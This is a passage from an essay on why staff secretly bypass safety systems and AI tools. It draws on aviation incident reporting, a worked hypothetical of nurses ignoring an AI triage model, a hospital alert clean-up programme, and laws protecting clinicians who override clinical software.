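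Other evidence supports the view that fear reduces reporting. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, says that a freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997, and that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident in which an airliner taking off from Amsterdam had to brake because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. A court found the controllers partly at fault but did not punish them. According to the aviation journalist Moxon, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol said the prosecution led to a 50% fall in reporting.

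More reports can show where to act, even if they don't necessarily make flying safer. The Danish reports showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a campaign on the problem in late 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Better reporting may explain the initial rise. The later fall is more encouraging because total reports stayed at about 3,700 a year. However, Christensen's figures can't show whether the campaign caused the fall.

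### From a bypassed score to a repair

Most employers have no outside body like NASA to receive reports, but they can investigate a bypass in a way that protects staff and checks what they say. Suppose an emergency department sees 3,000 patients a month. An AI model marks each arrival as urgent or able to wait, and a triage nurse must read its answer before deciding who sees a doctor first. An analyst finds that in 1,800 cases a month, the nurse entered her decision before opening the model's answer, kept the answer open for less than a second, and ticked a box to say she had used it.

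The department should limit the danger before it investigates. For now, it can treat a patient as urgent if either the nurse or the model classifies them that way. This should miss fewer sick patients than relying on either alone, as long as nurses keep making their own decisions first and the urgent queue doesn't become too long.

The department then checks whether the bypass is common. The log shows that 20 of the 24 nurses do it, on every shift, and most triage nurses at another hospital say they would do the same, so it is unlikely that a few careless people are to blame. If only one nurse were responsible, the department might start by talking to her about her training.

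Next, an outside interviewer asks the nurses for their reasons and withholds their names from managers. Fourteen say the model misses sick older patients, six say its answer comes too late, and five say they expect it to replace some of the nurses. Some give more than one reason.

The complaint about older patients is specific enough to test. The department takes a random sample of 600 bypassed cases, and two emergency doctors from elsewhere judge which patients needed urgent care. They don't see what the nurse or the model decided. The table shows how many of those patients the nurses and the model had each marked as urgent.

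| Patients in the sample | Needed urgent care | Nurse marked urgent | Model marked urgent | At least one marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 under 75 | 90 | 72 | 84 | 87 |
| 150 aged 75 or over | 40 | 36 | 20 | 38 |
| All 600 | 130 | 108 | 104 | 125 |

The nurses were right to ignore the model for older patients, because it missed half of those patients' emergencies, but they should have used it for younger patients, among whom it caught 12 more emergencies than they did. A manager who looked only at the overall totals, which are almost the same for the nurses and the model, might conclude that the bypass made no difference. Forcing the nurses to follow the model for everyone would have raised missed emergencies from 22 to 26.

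The temporary rule would have missed only five emergencies, but it would also have treated more non-urgent patients as urgent. Suppose the nurses wrongly marked 50 of the other 470 patients as urgent, and 95 were wrongly marked by a nurse, the model or both. Over a month's 1,800 bypassed cases, the rule would find 51 more emergencies and add 135 unnecessary urgent assessments, or four or five a day.

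The department should also worry about the 1,200 cases a month in which nurses followed the model as required, because these patients may be in the most danger. If the proportions are the same as in the sample, 300 of them are 75 or over, 80 of those 300 need urgent care, and the model misses 40 of the 80.

Nurses now need an honest way to disagree. The department adds an override button and a field for the reason, with "the score looks wrong" among the options. A nurse can mark a patient as urgent on her own, but needs a second nurse to agree before downgrading a patient the model has marked as urgent. Someone on each shift must also have the authority to deal with problems the button can't solve. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week trying and failing to find anyone who can override an AI scheduling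 system.

An engineer finds that the model relies heavily on fever and a fast pulse, which older people can lack even when they are seriously ill. The department stops using the model for patients aged 75 or over and asks the supplier to repair it. The department tests the new version on recent patients before using it for this age group again. If the repair fails, the department should withdraw the model for this group permanently. Withdrawal can also be right when a requirement achieves little. For example, when the medical-device company halved its query target, most of the queries that disappeared were filler.

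Finally, the department tells the nurses what it found, including that they had been missing emergencies in younger patients. Naviair similarly contacts controllers when it receives a report and again after analysing it. The department also announces that it will not punish anyone for past false ticks in the box, but will treat new ones as misconduct because nurses can now disagree openly.

One nurse's case is different because the log shows that she entered blood pressures for 11 patients whom nobody had measured. Her colleagues say they would never do this, and the model's weakness with older patients doesn't explain it. The department can accept her complaint about the model and still discipline her for inventing the measurements.

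### What clean-up programmes have achieved

Hospitals have tried similar reviews on rule-based alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The hospital's 419 alerts appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted only 1.5% of them. The programme ran in two rounds of about three months in 2020. Its 24 volunteers, most of whom had training in building parts of the records system, each chose alerts to review.

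The volunteers first studied an alert's logic, its history and how often staff accepted it. They then read some of the cases in which staff had rejected it, along with any comments, and contacted the people who saw it most. After checking the medical evidence, they proposed a change, discussed it with the people it would affect, tested it and monitored the results. According to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), the programme's sponsors or clinical committees made the final decision on proposed changes. The volunteers also competed for points, and the top three won a "golden mouse" trophy.

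After a review of 84 alerts, the hospital modified 42, switched off 10 and left 32 alone. The changes removed about 71,000 alerts a week, or roughly 15% of the total. McCoy and colleagues reduced their estimate to account for a fall in unmodified alerts over the same period, so it should not simply reflect quieter months during the pandemic.

More than half of the reduction came from switching off a single unnecessary alert about chronic care, which a primary-care doctor with no certification in building alerts had reviewed. The other changes together removed about 6% of the hospital's alerts. The work took fairly little time. The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and some volunteers needed only two hours, though others spent 20 or more.

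Fewer alerts are not always better, since a hospital could remove all of them by switching off the software. McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether patients came to less harm or whether staff paid more attention to the remaining alerts. But the volunteers left more than a third of the alerts they reviewed unchanged, which suggests that they weren't just deleting whatever annoyed them.

After the study of angry comments, Partners HealthCare began sending its alert team a daily email with every override comment from the previous 24 hours, highlighting those with angry wording. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the team could read them all and didn't need the trained classifier. Aaron and colleagues also recommend putting a contact link in each alert so that staff can report problems.

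Repairs like the one to the digoxin warning have cut the number of alerts, but it is less clear whether they get people who have secretly stopped using a system to start again. The accountants Markus studied kept resisting their system even after repairs, so an employer should check whether use recovers.

The Mayo Clinic also tries to prevent bad alerts from lasting. According to Al Wahsh and colleagues, people who propose a new alert there have had to report on its value within three months, and the committee in charge has since added continuous monitoring. An employer could demand the same kind of report from a manager who introduces a required AI tool.

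### Does protection excuse careless work?

California's legislators debated this objection in 2026 and passed a bill, AB 2575, to protect health workers who disagree with software that advises on patient care. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have stopped employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding the software or relying on it. Assemblymember Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly that workers otherwise risk blame if they follow a mistaken system and retaliation if they override it.

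A coalition led by hospitals and doctors opposed the bill, arguing in a letter published by the California Hospital Association that workers would be able to override the software "without review or supervision, which could lead to patient harm." Ortega replied that nurses would still have to meet the ordinary standard of care. The word "solely" also seems to permit disciplining a nurse who overrides a warning and then neglects the patient, though courts might have disagreed about where the override ended and the neglect began.

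Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. He signed another bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. California's clinicians therefore have a stronger claim to judge for themselves, but not the specific protection from retaliation that the vetoed bill would have given them.

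Under the vetoed bill's text, published by the California Legislature, a company or hospital whose software had allegedly harmed a patient also could not have escaped liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. Without such a rule, a hospital could require staff to consult a system and then blame them for relying on it.

The European Union protects a narrower group. Its Platform Work Directive covers companies such as delivery apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the staff who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the authority to override those systems' decisions. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) says these staff also have special protection from adverse treatment. Couriers who disagree with a decision can ask the platform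 to explain and review it. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate them.

Workers can also negotiate protection for themselves. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won limits on AI in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). But rules that protect nurses who openly override the software probably won't protect a nurse who ignores it and records that she followed it. This could be useful because it gives staff a reason to disagree openly. An employer can also protect overrides without excusing false records, and still review the overrides to find staff who need training.

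### When staff fear for their jobs

Supporters of AB 2575 raised safety and employment together. In a statement from National Nurses United (2026), the head of California's labour federation said the bill would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs." An employer may reasonably suspect that some safety complaints are really about staffing.

Dunham's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* (2026) describes research by Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School that supports this suspicion. Narayandas and Zhang argue that employees pretend to adopt AI when it threatens their sense of being good at their work. For example, a recruiter may keep her title and salary while a program chooses the candidates. Narayandas says that salespeople refused to enter data in early sales software because they feared it would expose how they won deals.

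In the triage case, five nurses feared for their jobs, but the model did miss half of the emergencies in older patients. If it had done well for every group of patients, the department should have told the nurses so and discussed their jobs openly. Narayandas thinks executives make resistance worse when they announce AI plans and job cuts together. A hospital that wants honest reports about a tool would therefore do better to keep staffing decisions out of its investigation of the tool.

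Testing every complaint could also delay a good system indefinitely. The employer can prioritise complaints that describe a particular failure or a serious danger, and set a deadline for the test results. Anger alone is a weak reason to suspend a system, since even at Partners it raised the odds of a fault by a factor of only about 2.4.

### When to enforce the rule or punish someone

While an organisation investigates, people may be bypassing a safeguard that works. A temporary measure such as the department's either-or rule is often the best answer, but some safeguards have no good substitute. An employer should enforce a check immediately if skipping it could cause severe harm, there is good evidence that it works, and staff are able to do it. The two-person confirmation that backup mode removed on the USS John S. McCain is a good candidate for immediate enforcement. If staff can't do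 the check, for example because the scanner is broken or the patient has no wristband, the employer has to supply the equipment or another check before enforcement can help.

Immediate enforcement is harder to justify when nobody knows how well the system performs on the bypassed cases. In the triage example, enforcement would have caused more missed emergencies, even though the model was better than the nurses for most patients.

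Discipline is appropriate when someone invents safety data, bypasses a check for personal gain, or knowingly exposes others to a serious and unjustified risk. It is also appropriate when someone keeps falsifying records after the employer has provided a safe and workable way to disagree. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist whose scheme appears in the Roadmap, suggests a warning for people who cut corners for their own benefit and dismissal for people who are reckless. Under his scheme, managers must also answer for violations, for example by explaining how they came to approve a procedure that nobody could follow.

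Managers can commit misconduct too. Denmark punishes officials who breach the confidentiality of a safety report, and an employer needs a similar rule for supervisors who try to identify or punish staff who reported a problem. It should also discipline a supervisor who tells staff to tick the box whether or not they have used the system, because that supervisor is responsible for many false records.
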